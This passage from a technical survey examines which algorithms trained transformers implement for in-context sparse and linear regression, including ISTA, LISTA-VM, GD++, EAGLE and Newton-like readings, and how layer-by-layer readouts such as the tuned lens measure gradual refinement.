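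The second explanation is plausible, because the restricted-support test seems to contain an example. If the last ten rows of every M_k are zero, the last ten entries of the estimate stay at zero, and LISTA-VM behaves exactly like the version that was given the support. Plain LISTA-VM could therefore have reached an error of 0.07 with suitable weights. If it was also trained on the restricted vectors, as the description of the setup suggests, its training failed to find such weights. The transformers' training found some equally good solution.

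The training differed in other ways too. LISTA-VM was trained on 17 million problems to reduce the distance to x*, while the transformers were trained on nearly four times as many to predict measurements at every prompt length. LISTA-VM has 401 trainable parameters per layer, compared with 21,168 in the attention matrices of one layer of the small transformer.

LISTA-VM is also the name of a whole family of algorithms. *Learned iterative networks* (2025), a survey, calls such a network "merely a choice of neural network architecture", which concerns how to compute an answer more than which answer to compute. The claim that a transformer runs LISTA-VM is therefore not very informative unless M_k and θ_k are specified. In the main experiment, all 20 positions are interchangeable, and reversing the sign of any entry of x* along with its column leaves the problem unchanged. Because of these symmetries,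 if the best M_k are unique, they must be multiples of the identity, and the optimiser that fits this task is ISTA with 12 learned step sizes and 12 learned thresholds.

#### Evidence from the readout

One experimental result concerns the trained network's internal vectors. After the last layer of LISTA-VM, the final position's vector contains both the estimate x̂ and the new row r, but a linear readout cannot multiply them to compute the prediction rᵀx̂. Liu, Zhou and colleagues therefore also tried a readout that multiplies the final vector by a matrix and then by r. This readout gave lower errors than the linear one with few examples, but the difference almost vanished with more.

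They obtained very similar results when they fixed this readout's matrix to the one in their proof, which takes the inner product of r with the entries reserved for the estimate. The small transformer can thus place a usable estimate of x* in those entries, as the construction does. With the readout fixed, however, the transformer has to learn to put the estimate there to predict well, and it could compute the estimate by any method.

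A more informative test would change the scale of x*. LISTA-VM's thresholds are fixed after training, so a much larger x* should leave false nonzero entries, as happened with x* = (3, 0, 0) in the three-vector example. A method closer to trying every support would be unaffected. Differentiating the prediction with respect to r would show which of these happens.

### What training is known to find

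Bai and colleagues prove that, with enough training prompts, the transformer weights that minimise the training loss on sparse regression predict nearly as well as the ISTA construction. The theorem assumes that training reaches this minimum. It also bounds only the prediction error, so weights that implement a completely different method would satisfy it equally well.

They also showed that a transformer can contain more than one algorithm. In one construction, it runs ridge regression with several penalties on part of the prompt, measures the errors on the rest, and uses the penalty with the lowest error. In an experiment on ordinary regression with two noise levels, one trained transformer came close to the best ridge predictor for each level. A similar mechanism could choose λ for the Lasso from the prompt, in which case the model's predictions would not match those of the Lasso with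 any single fixed λ.

Other proofs analyse training by gradient descent, but for simpler tasks. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (2026) covers one-layer transformers. In one of its examples, the model has to find the relevant one of several groups of variables and apply a linear formula to it. The relevant group is the same for every input, so the weights can store it, whereas in-context sparse recovery requires finding a new support for each prompt. *Transformer Learns Optimal Variable Selection in Group-Sparse Classification* (2025) treats a related classification task, and *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) analyses training on in-context regression without sparsity.

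### A different account from inside the network

Chen, Zhao and Zou (2024), in *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, examined the attention heads of transformers trained on sparse regression and proposed a different algorithm. Each problem had 16 unknowns, at most 4 of them nonzero. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much the prediction error rose. In the first layer all the heads mattered, while in each later layer a single head mattered much more than the others.

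To check this, they removed all but the most important head from every layer after the first and briefly retrained the model. Linear probes for reading the prediction from each layer's output did almost equally well on the pruned and original models. A transformer with only one head in every layer, including the first, did worse.

LISTA-VM does not obviously explain the first layer's behavior. It starts from x_0 = 0, so the two heads that handle x_k contribute nothing in the first layer, which should therefore need fewer heads than the rest. The single dominant head in later layers is easier to reconcile with LISTA-VM, which needs four heads only because ReLU discards negative numbers. With linear attention, one head could compute the whole gradient step.

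Chen, Zhao and Zou suggest that the first layer prepares the data and the later layers run gradient descent on the result. For each unknown j, the first layer would compute the average product of the measurements and the entries in column j of A,

c_j = (1/m) × the sum over i of A_ij b_i,

and multiply column j by c_j. If the columns are nearly uncorrelated, c_j is large where x* has a large entry and close to zero outside the support. Gradient descent on the rescaled columns is the same as gradient descent on the original ones with the preconditioner diag(c_1², c_2², …), so entries with little correlation barely move.

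In the three-vector example, the correlations are (0.5, −0.25, −0.25), so the first entry moves four times as fast as the others for the same gradient. Starting from zero, ordinary gradient descent converges to (0.667, −0.333, −0.333), and the rescaled version converges to (0.889, −0.111, −0.111). Rescaling makes the false entries much smaller but doesn't set them to zero, whereas LISTA-VM with shrinking thresholds converges to (1, 0, 0). The two accounts therefore imply different implicit estimates. The preconditioner is also part of the weights in LISTA-VM, while in rescaled gradient descent the first layer computes it from each prompt.

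To test for the preparation step, Chen, Zhao and Zou took the first layer's output at positions without a measurement and ran gradient descent on those vectors. Gradient descent gave better results with four or eight heads than with one. This suggests that several heads together make the data easier to fit. It does not show that they multiply each column by its correlation, since other transformations could also help. For the later layers, Chen, Zhao and Zou rely mainly on earlier studies of ordinary linear regression.

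Chen, Zhao and Zou's bounds show the algorithm to be comparable to the Lasso, up to logarithmic factors, when there are at least as many examples as unknowns, but worse when there are fewer, as in the experiments of Liu, Zhou and colleagues. The bounds therefore don't account for the transformer of Garg and colleagues, which nearly matched the Lasso with half as many examples as unknowns. The analysis also leaves out the transformer's feed-forward networks, which would carry out LISTA-VM's thresholding.

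## Linear-attention transformers: one update under several names

A threshold makes a transformer's layers hard to write out as formulas, so much of the work on named algorithms in transformers drops the assumption that x* is sparse. The prompt still has example rows r_i, their measurements b_i, and a last row r whose measurement the transformer must predict. The task is then in-context linear regression, which least squares solves.

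Researchers often simplify the transformer as well, using linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Without feed-forward networks, each layer is then a cubic polynomial in its input, and multiplying out the polynomials shows what the network computes. Several groups did this and found nearly the same update, but gave it different names.

### One attention layer as a gradient step

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave weights with which one linear-attention layer takes one gradient step. Position i holds the pair (r_i, b_i), and the last position holds (r, 0). The layer adds to each position j the sum over the examples of (k_i·q_j)v_i. Let the keys k_i and queries q_j be the rows themselves, and let the value v_i be −ηb_i, written into the measurement's entry. The layer then changes b_j to

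b_j − η × the sum over i of b_i r_iᵀr_j = b_j − r_jᵀx_1, with x_1 = ηAᵀb.

The vector x_1 is the first iterate of gradient descent from zero, so the layer replaces each measurement with its residual. The last position starts at 0 and ends at −rᵀx_1, so flipping its sign gives the prediction, rᵀx_1. A second layer applies the same operation to the residuals, which amounts to a second gradient step.

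In the three-vector example with η = 2/3, the layer turns the measurements (1, 0) into (0, 0). For the query r = (1, 0, 0), it gives −0.667, which is the negative of the first entry of x_1.

In this construction, the residual stream holds only the residuals and the prediction that x_k implies, not the iterate x_k itself. The ISTA construction of Bai and colleagues stores x_k at every position.

To test whether training produces these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on random problems with 10 unknowns and 10 examples, and compared it with one gradient descent step of the best size. The two had the same loss, and the derivatives of their predictions with respect to r, which give the implicit estimates, were almost the same. After one rescaling, the trained weights looked like the constructed ones, and the average of the two sets worked equally well. On larger inputs,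 their losses rose together. When the researchers applied the layer 50 times, scaling each update by 0.75, its loss fell just as gradient descent's did.

This evidence is unusually complete, covering outputs, estimates, weights and behaviour outside the training conditions. But a single layer could have learned few other rules. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that no rule such a layer can represent has a lower expected loss than one step of gradient descent.

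The match also depends on the simplified architecture. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, one softmax attention head could not match a gradient step, but two heads came much closer because their unwanted terms largely cancelled. When rows and measurements were in separate positions, a two-layer network matched one gradient step, apparently because its first layer copied each measurement next to its row.

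### GD++: changing the inputs too

Deeper networks outperformed the same number of gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their layers also change the rows,

r_j ← r_j − γAᵀAr_j,

for the examples and the query alike, while updating the measurements as before. They named this variant GD++. A single head can do both jobs if its values also carry the rows, multiplied by −γ.

The extra step evens out the curvature. An eigenvalue λ of AᵀA becomes λ(1 − γλ)², which shrinks large eigenvalues more than small ones as long as γλ is not too close to 1. With 25 examples, the eigenvalues in 10,000 random problems lay between 0.097 and 7.7, and a trained network had γ = 0.099. Applying the formula once maps this range to values between 0.095 and 1.5, which reduces the ratio of largest to smallest from about 80 to about 16.

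A network that applied one layer twice matched GD++ in its predictions and, after rescaling, in its weights. A five-layer network with separate weights matched the predictions almost perfectly once GD++ had its own η and γ for each layer. But averaging the network's weights with those of the GD++ construction raised the loss, and its predictions matched less closely far from the training conditions. Von Oswald and colleagues suspect that their correction missed some rescalings between layers. So when layers have separate weights, the evidence for GD++ comes mostly from the network's predictions.

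### A preconditioner computed from the prompt

Suppose that one layer only changes the rows, multiplying them by H = I − γAᵀA, and the next only takes a gradient step. The prediction is then

(Hr)ᵀη(AH)ᵀb = rᵀ(ηH²Aᵀb),

which is a gradient step on the original data with H² as the preconditioner. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proposed this reading. Unlike M_k in LISTA-VM, H depends on the prompt. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) reports a later result for networks that repeat one linear-attention layer. The weights with the lowest expected loss implement several steps of preconditioned gradient descent adapted to the data, and an idealised form of training converges to them quickly.

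*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with suitable constants, GD++ reaches error ε after a number of layers proportional to log κ + log log(1/ε), where κ is the condition number. This is faster than ordinary gradient descent, and usually only second-order methods such as Newton's achieve it. It is possible because each layer is cubic in its input. The highest power of AᵀA in the estimate is ℓ − 1 after ℓ gradient steps, but it can reach (3^ℓ − 3)/2 after ℓ linear-attention layers. For ℓ = 5, these powers are 4 and 120.

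Vladymyrov and colleagues also showed that the training data shape the rule. They added noise to the measurements and varied its level from prompt to prompt. The best estimate then shrinks the least-squares solution, and shrinks it more when there is more noise. GD++ behaved as if every prompt had the same noise level. Networks trained on the varied prompts did better, using two couplings that GD++ lacks. One rescales the measurements by a factor that depends on the sum of their squares, which tends to be larger in noisier prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, concludes more generally that in-context learning is algorithmic but that its algorithm depends on the training distribution.

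### Standard transformers and Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, studied a standard transformer, with softmax and feed-forward networks. It had 12 layers and the same training as the models of Garg and colleagues, on problems with 20 unknowns and up to 40 examples. They compared its layers with iterative Newton, which improves an approximate inverse M of S = AᵀA:

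M_{k+1} = 2M_k − M_kSM_k, and x_k = M_kAᵀb.

If a fraction e of the error along an eigenvector remains after one step, e² remains after the next.

Fu and colleagues retrained a linear readout at each layer to get a prediction from it. They measured similarity both as the cosine between the two methods' prediction errors over all prompt lengths and as the cosine between their implied estimates, which they found by fitting a vector to each method's predictions on many queries. For each layer, they chose the number of solver steps that gave the highest similarity.

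By the first measure, each layer from the third to the ninth advanced by about three Newton steps, while the number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially. The ninth layer's best matches were 20 Newton steps, with a similarity of 0.993, and about 900 gradient descent steps, with a similarity of 0.986. In a summary comparison, Fu and colleagues report similarities of 0.991 for Newton's method and 0.957 for gradient descent.

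The evidence here comes from the number of steps, because both methods fit closely when they run long enough. By the second measure, gradient descent even fits the last layers slightly better than Newton does (0.978 against 0.974). The two methods are closely related. If iterative Newton starts from M_0 = αI, then after k steps it leaves a fraction (1 − αλ)^(2^k) of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, exactly as 2^k gradient steps of size α do. (Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of S, so their two sequences are similar but not identical.) Matching a transformer's estimates to a method's can therefore show how fast the transformer converges without showing how it computes them.

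In a second test, half the input directions had 100 times the variance of the others, and their orientation changed at random with every prompt. The transformer still matched 21 Newton steps, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. This is evidence against plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, and against a preconditioner stored in the weights, which cannot suit every orientation. Gradient descent with varied step sizes, such as Chebyshev steps, would need fewer steps because the spread of variances was the same in every prompt. The test does not rule out GD++, which computes its preconditioner from the prompt.

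BFGS, which builds up curvature information from successive gradients, showed the same steady relation to the layers as iterative Newton, so Fu and colleagues do not claim that the transformer runs Newton specifically. They proved that a transformer can run k Newton steps in k + 8 layers. With 12 layers, that construction allows only four steps, but the trained network matched about 20, so it must work differently. Giannou, Yang and colleagues showed in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) that linear attention alone can take one Newton step for matrix inversion in two layers.

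GD++ has a second-order rate, which leaves open whether to call it gradient descent or a second-order method. Vladymyrov and colleagues treat it as a form of gradient descent and offer its rate as a plausible explanation of the Newton-like behaviour. Fu and colleagues cite the same rate as support for their own claim of a second-order method.

### Filling in a missing block

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, tried to settle what the update is by extracting it from the weights. Their task generalises regression. Each prompt is a table with four blocks, and the network has to fill in the last one:

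| | Inputs | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | A | B |
| Queries | C | D (hidden) |

If B has one column and C one row, this is in-context regression. When the whole table has the same rank as A, D = CA⁺B, where A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A. Statisticians call this the Nyström completion.

The training tables were 20 × 20, with a hidden 2 × 2 block. They had rank 10 and a condition number of around 1,000, and half contained a little noise. The networks learned only from the squared error on D and received no equations.

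Lutz and colleagues trained the models separately in three regimes. In the unconstrained regime, attention had its full width. In the compute-limited regime, queries and keys had only five dimensions, which reduced the computation in each layer. The distributed regime simulated several machines that each held some of the examples. Each machine had its own attention head, which could compare only the examples on that machine.

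#### From weights to a rule

The researchers began the extraction by cutting the number of heads per layer from eight to one, which hardly changed the error. They then set small weights to zero and replaced the rest with a few shared values, checking that the predictions stayed about as good. In the unconstrained regime, this left only zeros and multiples of the identity matrix, with three numbers per layer. The pattern was the same over ten training runs.

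Multiplying out such a layer gives a rule with two lines, one for the examples and one for the queries:

A ← A − ηρAAᵀA, B ← B − ηρAAᵀB

C ← C − γρCAᵀA, D ← D + γρCAᵀB

Here D starts at zero and ρ is 1/‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the current largest singular value of A. Lutz and colleagues call the rule EAGLE, short for Emergent Algorithm for Global Low-rank Estimation.

The other regimes gave versions of the same rule. With narrow attention, each layer worked on five random combinations of the 18 examples, a technique numerical analysts call sketching. In the distributed regime, each machine ran the update on its own examples, and the machines averaged the resulting changes to C and D. They shared only these changes, although the architecture allowed them to send much more.

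To check the extracted rule, Lutz and colleagues ran it alongside the networks and compared the whole table after each layer. These are the mean squared differences per entry, in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Regime | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 2.36 | 5.27 | 3.70 | 2.16 |
| Distributed | 0.62 | 1.40 | 1.28 | 1.32 |
| Compute-limited | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

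All of them are below 6·10⁻⁴. The largest corresponds to a typical difference of 0.023 per entry, in tables whose entries start at around 0.3. This test is stricter than comparing predictions because it covers everything the layer passes on. But Lutz and colleagues give no such figures for a rival rule, so it is hard to judge how large the differences would have been for a wrong rule. In the compute-limited regime, the extraction also took the random combinations from the weights, so close agreement there is less surprising.

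The training data partly explains why the weights are simple. Rotating the examples among themselves changes neither the distribution of the tables nor the correct answer. If the best weights are unique up to rescaling, they must share this symmetry, and only multiples of the identity do. In that case, training only had to find a few numbers per layer. The compute-limited networks could not represent a full identity matrix, and a random projection is a natural substitute.

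### How the conditioning works

The first line of EAGLE multiplies A and B by the same matrix, so if B = AX before a layer, the same X still satisfies this equation afterwards. The second line adds γρCAᵀAX to D and subtracts the same amount from CX, so D + CX never changes. Once the queries C have shrunk to zero, D is the correct answer.

Each layer removes a fraction γσ²/‖A‖² of what is left of the query along a direction with singular value σ. With γ = 1, one layer removes everything along the strongest direction, but only 1% along a direction whose singular value is a tenth of the largest.

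The first line fixes this by changing each singular value σ to σ(1 − ησ²/‖A‖²). With η = 1/3 and singular values of 1 and 0.1, the large one drops to 0.667 and the small one only to 0.0997, so their ratio falls from 10 to about 6.7. A second step lowers it to 4.5. The last column shows how much of the query remains in the weak direction when γ = 1.

| Layers | Ratio of singular values | Fraction of the query left |
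|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 6.69 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 4.49 | 0.968 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 0.821 |
| 6 | 1.18 | 0.360 |
| 7 | 1.035 | 0.103 |
| 8 | 1.0017 | 0.007 |
| 9 | 1.000004 | 0.00002 |

At first each layer divides the ratio by about 1.5, so this phase takes a number of layers proportional to log κ. Near 1 the convergence becomes quadratic, with each layer leaving a distance from 1 of about 1.5 times the square of the previous distance. By the theorem of Lutz and colleagues, the two phases together take on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε) layers. Gradient descent with step 1/‖A‖² would need about 495 steps to get as far in the weak direction as EAGLE does in eight.

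Lutz and colleagues mainly compare EAGLE with conjugate gradients, the standard iterative method for such problems. The number of iterations grows in proportion to κ for conjugate gradients and to κ² for gradient descent. At κ = 10,000, EAGLE needed about 100 times fewer iterations than conjugate gradients. But each EAGLE iteration multiplies whole matrices, while conjugate gradients multiplies a matrix by a few vectors, so at the tested size of 240 × 240, an EAGLE iteration takes on the order of 100 times more arithmetic. A direct solver solves the whole problem with roughly as much arithmetic as one or a few EAGLE iterations, and Lutz and colleagues acknowledge that EAGLE matches such solvers only up to a logarithmic factor.

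The theorem also describes the rule's behavior over many iterations. At η = 1/3, four layers would lower a condition number of 1,000 only to about 200, so a network of that depth would not reach the quadratic phase.

### The learned constants

Lutz and colleagues found that the trained networks used η of about 1 and γ of about 1.9, rather than η = 1/3 and γ = 1. Taken literally, η = 1 would be harmful because the first layer would set the largest singular value to zero. With γ = 1.9, that layer would also overshoot the answer in that direction by 90%, and later layers could not correct the error.

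This is because ρ means different things in the two cases. The theorem uses the norm of the current prompt's A, while the network's multipliers are fixed after training and scaled to the largest norm in a typical training batch. If a prompt's ‖A‖² is a third of that maximum, η = 1 acts on it like 1/3, and γ = 1.9 acts like 0.63.

The ratio of the constants still differs, at 1.92 in the networks and 3 in the theorem, but this seems to matter little. In the appendix's tests on problems with 15 unknowns, multiplying the ratio by anything between 0.2 and 2 hardly affected EAGLE's accuracy, and neither did scaling both constants together over the same range. (Another passage of the appendix uses η = 1 and γ = 3, but with ρ a third as large, which is equivalent to the theorem's choice.) This tolerance is useful in a solver, but it also means we can infer little from good performance about which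 constants a network has learned.

### Which predictions separate the names

Lutz and colleagues reject the name GD++ for two reasons. Gradient descent adjusts a parameter vector, while the transformer maps data to data and no such vector appears in its training. They also consider the rule closer to a Newton–Schulz loop wrapped around direct prediction. Newton–Schulz is a classical iteration that drives a matrix's nonzero singular values to 1. With η = 1/3 and A rescaled after each layer, the first line of EAGLE is exactly this iteration.

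The objection about the parameter vector is weak as mathematics. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that at every layer of a linear transformer for regression, whatever its weights, the query's output is the inner product of r with some vector computed from the examples. That vector is an implicit estimate of x*, up to sign. The appendix of Lutz and colleagues even writes EAGLE in this form. With W as the estimate, the second line becomes

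W ← W + γρAᵀ(B − AW),

which is a gradient step on the conditioned data. So Newton–Schulz describes the first line well and gradient descent describes the second. Lutz and colleagues are right that the network alternates between the two at every layer, and does not finish conditioning before it starts to predict.

They also call GD++ the same update, which is true of its predictions but not of everything inside the network. In GD++, the rows of the examples and the query share one constant, and all the measurements share the other. In EAGLE, the examples share one constant, and the queries and answers share the other. The groupings differ because a position holds one example in GD++ and one column of the table above in EAGLE. If we exchange the roles of the two constants, the networks' predictions agree after every layer for any prompt, but their transformed queries and measurements do not.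 We could therefore tell the networks apart by comparing their residual streams, but not by comparing their predictions.

Some of the other names imply different predictions, which two tests can distinguish. One test multiplies every input in the prompt by 3 and leaves the measurements unchanged, so the correct answer stays the same. The other uses inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, as Fu and colleagues did.

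| Reading | Inputs three times as large | Uneven directions, new orientation each time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with learned step sizes | Overshoots or diverges | Slow |
| Preconditioner stored in the weights | Overshoots or diverges | Slow |
| GD++ with learned constants | Overshoots or diverges | Fast |
| EAGLE with ρ computed from the prompt | Unaffected | Fast |
| Iterative Newton, scaled to the prompt | Unaffected | Fast |

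The available evidence suggests that trained linear transformers belong in the GD++ row. The ones von Oswald and colleagues trained lost accuracy quickly on inputs larger than those in training. Lutz and colleagues saw occasional spikes in the training loss, which they suspect came from prompts with an unusually large ‖A‖. Their networks thus run EAGLE with constants fitted to the training data, without the per-prompt adjustment that makes the published rule a general-purpose solver. LISTA with shrinking thresholds had the same weakness when x* was larger than expected.

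### Beyond linear attention

All the update rules that researchers have read directly from weights come from linear attention and synthetic data. Lutz and colleagues used random low-rank tables and left open whether networks with nonlinear layers find the same rule. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) points to two gaps between such studies and standard transformers: the architectures differ, and a network that can represent a precise algorithm may still fail to learn it.

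Small changes to the setting can produce other update rules. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) studies a transformer layer trained on targets produced by gradient descent on a classification task. The layer learned a normalised version of gradient descent instead.

*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that fits a straight line by computing the least-squares formula directly, and describes the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent as unclear. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), found that a small trained transformer was about as accurate as four gradient steps, though it seemed too small to run four. The follow-up takes this as support for the direct formula. But one layer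 of GD++ also makes more progress than one gradient step, so the result doesn't show whether the transformer uses the direct formula or a variant of gradient descent.

All the methods in the table above approach the least-squares solution if they converge. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) tested whether transformers compute that solution. If a transformer does, a prompt altered to change its prediction should change an exact least-squares solver's prediction in the same way. But their predictions differed more as the attacker's target moved away from the training distribution, and the gap was considerably larger for attacks designed against the transformer than for those designed against least squares.

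## Standard transformers measured layer by layer

Researchers multiplied out the layers of linear attention models, but a standard language model has far too many weights for that. More simply, they can test whether its prediction improves from layer to layer, as a solver's estimate does.

### A classifier that improves only at the end

In *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026) trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model with 24 layers, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They then applied the classifier's output step to the vectors after every layer and computed the test loss. The loss stayed high until the last few layers, with a spike at layer 19.

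Even transformers designed as unrolled descent algorithms can fail to make steady progress from layer to layer. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues trained two such models. The layers of the Unrolled Transformer (UT) come from a descent method for an energy function. The Deep Unfolded Sequential Transformer (DUST) combines attention with soft thresholding, as in LISTA, to reconstruct video frames. After ordinary training on video, DUST's reconstruction error did not fall steadily through the layers in networks with three, five or seven layers.

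Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues give two reasons. First, the energy is guaranteed to fall only if the weights satisfy certain conditions, which training does not enforce. Second, the layers are designed to lower the energy, while training lowers the reconstruction error. A layer can lower one and raise the other, just as the LISTA network with shrinking thresholds raised the Lasso objective as it approached x*. Their plots show the reconstruction error, so they don't show whether the energy fell.

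### Making the layers descend

To get steady progress, Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues applied the layerwise constraints that Hadou and colleagues had used for unrolled solvers to the training loss. After each layer, the average loss had to be at most 1 − α times its value after the previous layer. In the video experiments they also limited the loss after the first layer, because a network could otherwise meet the constraints by starting from a very large loss.

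With the constraints, RoBERTa's average loss fell smoothly, but its loss on individual reviews was less regular. In a model trained with α = 0.2, the median ratio between the losses of successive layers was 0.82, close to the intended 0.8, although the loss still rose in about 29% of the steps.

The main benefit was robustness to noise. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues tested the models on inputs with many levels of added Gaussian noise, some well above those used in training. For text, they measured the area under the accuracy-versus-noise curve, where higher is better. For video, they averaged the reconstruction error over the noise levels, so lower is better. The table shows selected results, including some of the worst.

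| Model and data | Layers | Measure | With constraints | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 24 | Area under accuracy curve | 1.789 | 1.702 |
| UT, film reviews | 9 | Area under accuracy curve | 1.680 | 1.676 |
| Vision Transformer, UCSD video | 12 | Mean error | 12.7 | 14.6 |
| DUST, Avenue video | 5 | Mean error | 14.7 | 28.3 |
| UT, ShanghaiTech video | 7 | Mean error | 18.5 | 12.7 |
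| DUST, ShanghaiTech video | 7 | Mean error | 138.4 | 13.5 |

RoBERTa did better with the constraints in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and training noise. In a separate test with very noisy reviews, strengthening the constraint raised its accuracy from 65% to over 75%, while accuracy at noise levels seen in training fell by less than 0.3%. The constraints gave almost no improvement on text for UT, whose layers were already based on a descent method.

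The video results are more mixed. The constrained network had lower average error in 74 of the 105 settings. In four others, its error exceeded 100 because training failed to satisfy the constraints. The large gains for DUST are also hard to attribute to the constraints, since the constrained version used a separate dictionary in each layer while the unconstrained version used one dictionary throughout.

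Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions. A GPT-5 judge rated the constrained and unconstrained versions equally good with clean inputs, but the constrained version won about 70% of the comparisons with heavy noise. One of the unconstrained model's answers, to a question about playing Atari games, turned into a long list of monitors, mice and "moose".

As with unrolled solvers, the ordinary loss does not reward progress before the last layer. RoBERTa's accuracy on clean reviews was about the same with and without the constraints, so a transformer can classify well even if its loss does not fall steadily from layer to layer. It is harder to tell whether the unconstrained model's earlier layers were really making no progress, because the measurement depends on the method used to turn an intermediate vector into a prediction.

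### A readout made for the last layer

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues applied the same readout, a linear map followed by a softmax, to all 24 layers. In the unconstrained model, training had fitted this readout only to the last layer, so an earlier layer could contain the same information in a form the readout cannot use.

Suppose the readout takes a review's score from entry 1 of the residual stream, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−score)) when the review is positive. By layer 10 the network has computed a score of 3, but it keeps this score in entry 2 and copies it to entry 1 only in layer 24, the last layer. The loss is then 0.69 through layer 23, the same as for a coin flip, and drops to 0.05 at layer 24. If layer 19 also writes −3 into entry 1 for some other purpose and layer 20 removes it, the loss jumps to 3.05 at layer 19. The curve is then flat except for a spike and a late drop, much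 like RoBERTa's, even though the network had computed the score by layer 10.

The constrained model's training used the readout at every layer, so each layer had to produce predictions in a form the readout could decode. The smoother curve may come partly from this common format and only partly from earlier progress on the task. Fitting a separate readout to each layer of both models would help distinguish the two causes.

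#### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Researchers had met the same problem in language models. In 2020, a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which takes the vector h_l after layer l and applies the model's own final step:

LayerNorm(h_l) W_U.

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and the matrix W_U converts it into a score for every word or word piece in the vocabulary. Applying these two steps right after an intermediate layer is the same as deleting all the later layers. In GPT-2, the predictions from successive layers approached the model's final prediction fairly steadily.

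*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often returned the input word itself in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it also systematically favoured some words. Averaged over many texts, its word frequencies differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

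Belrose and colleagues traced these faults to changes in how the layers represent information. Their tuned lens corrects for this with a trained matrix M_l and vector c_l for each layer:

LayerNorm(M_l h_l + c_l) W_U.

Training adjusts M_l and c_l to bring the prediction as close as possible to the model's final one, while the language model stays fixed. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens and was far less biased. Its predictions tended to improve smoothly with depth, so when the logit lens shows no improvement across several layers, that can be an artefact of the readout.

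A probe can also use information that the model doesn't use. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues looked for the directions in the residual stream that most influenced the tuned lens, then erased them from the model one at a time. In one layer of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, so the lens mostly used features that the later layers also used.

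However, fitted readouts make steady improvement easier to find. Suppose a layer leaves everything in the residual stream intact and adds new features in unused directions. The best readout after that layer can ignore the new features and do as well as before, apart from effects of the rescaling. Its loss can rise only if the layer makes existing information harder to extract. Many residual networks should therefore show a smooth curve under the tuned lens, whether or not they run a descent algorithm.

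It also matters which target the layers are compared with, as it did for networks that could approach either the Lasso solution or the true vector. The tuned lens learns to match the model's final prediction, which can be wrong. Belrose and colleagues gave three models prompts whose worked examples had incorrect labels. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one, so the later layers were moving the prediction towards the model's final answer but away from the correct one.

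### Evidence for gradual refinement

The idea that layers refine an estimate is older than these lenses. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber proposed in 2016 that residual networks, which add each layer's output to a running vector as transformers do, learn "unrolled iterative estimation". In 2017, Jastrzębski and colleagues tested a more specific version of this idea on image classifiers, and Belrose and colleagues later repeated that test on Pythia 6.9B.

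The test uses a first-order approximation. If layer l adds a small update f_l to the vector h_l, the loss measured with the final readout changes by about

⟨f_l, gradient of the loss at h_l⟩.

If a layer lowers the loss, its update should therefore have a negative inner product with the gradient. In Pythia, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time in every layer. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but the vectors had over eight million entries. The cosine between random vectors with that many entries would rarely reach a magnitude of 0.0006.

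This is good evidence that the updates tend to lower the loss, but poor evidence that they are gradient descent steps, which would have a cosine of −1. With a cosine of −0.05, only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest could prepare information for later layers or for other words in the text. The small cosine does not rule out preconditioned gradient descent, whose steps can be almost perpendicular to the gradient. Some alignment is unavoidable, because a trained model's loss is lower after the last layer than before the first, so its updates must lower the loss on average.

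Transformers also tolerate missing layers. Belrose and colleagues removed each of Pythia's 32 layers in turn. Only the first proved crucial; removing any other barely changed the loss. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) describes similar findings by other groups. Language models usually keep working with one layer skipped or two neighbouring layers swapped, unless those layers are among the first or last few. One group removed half of a model's layers with little effect on a broad test of knowledge. Mathematical problems are the main exception.

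This tolerance fits the idea of small, similar corrections. Networks without residual connections lack it, as earlier work on image classifiers had shown.

### The same curve from two different computations

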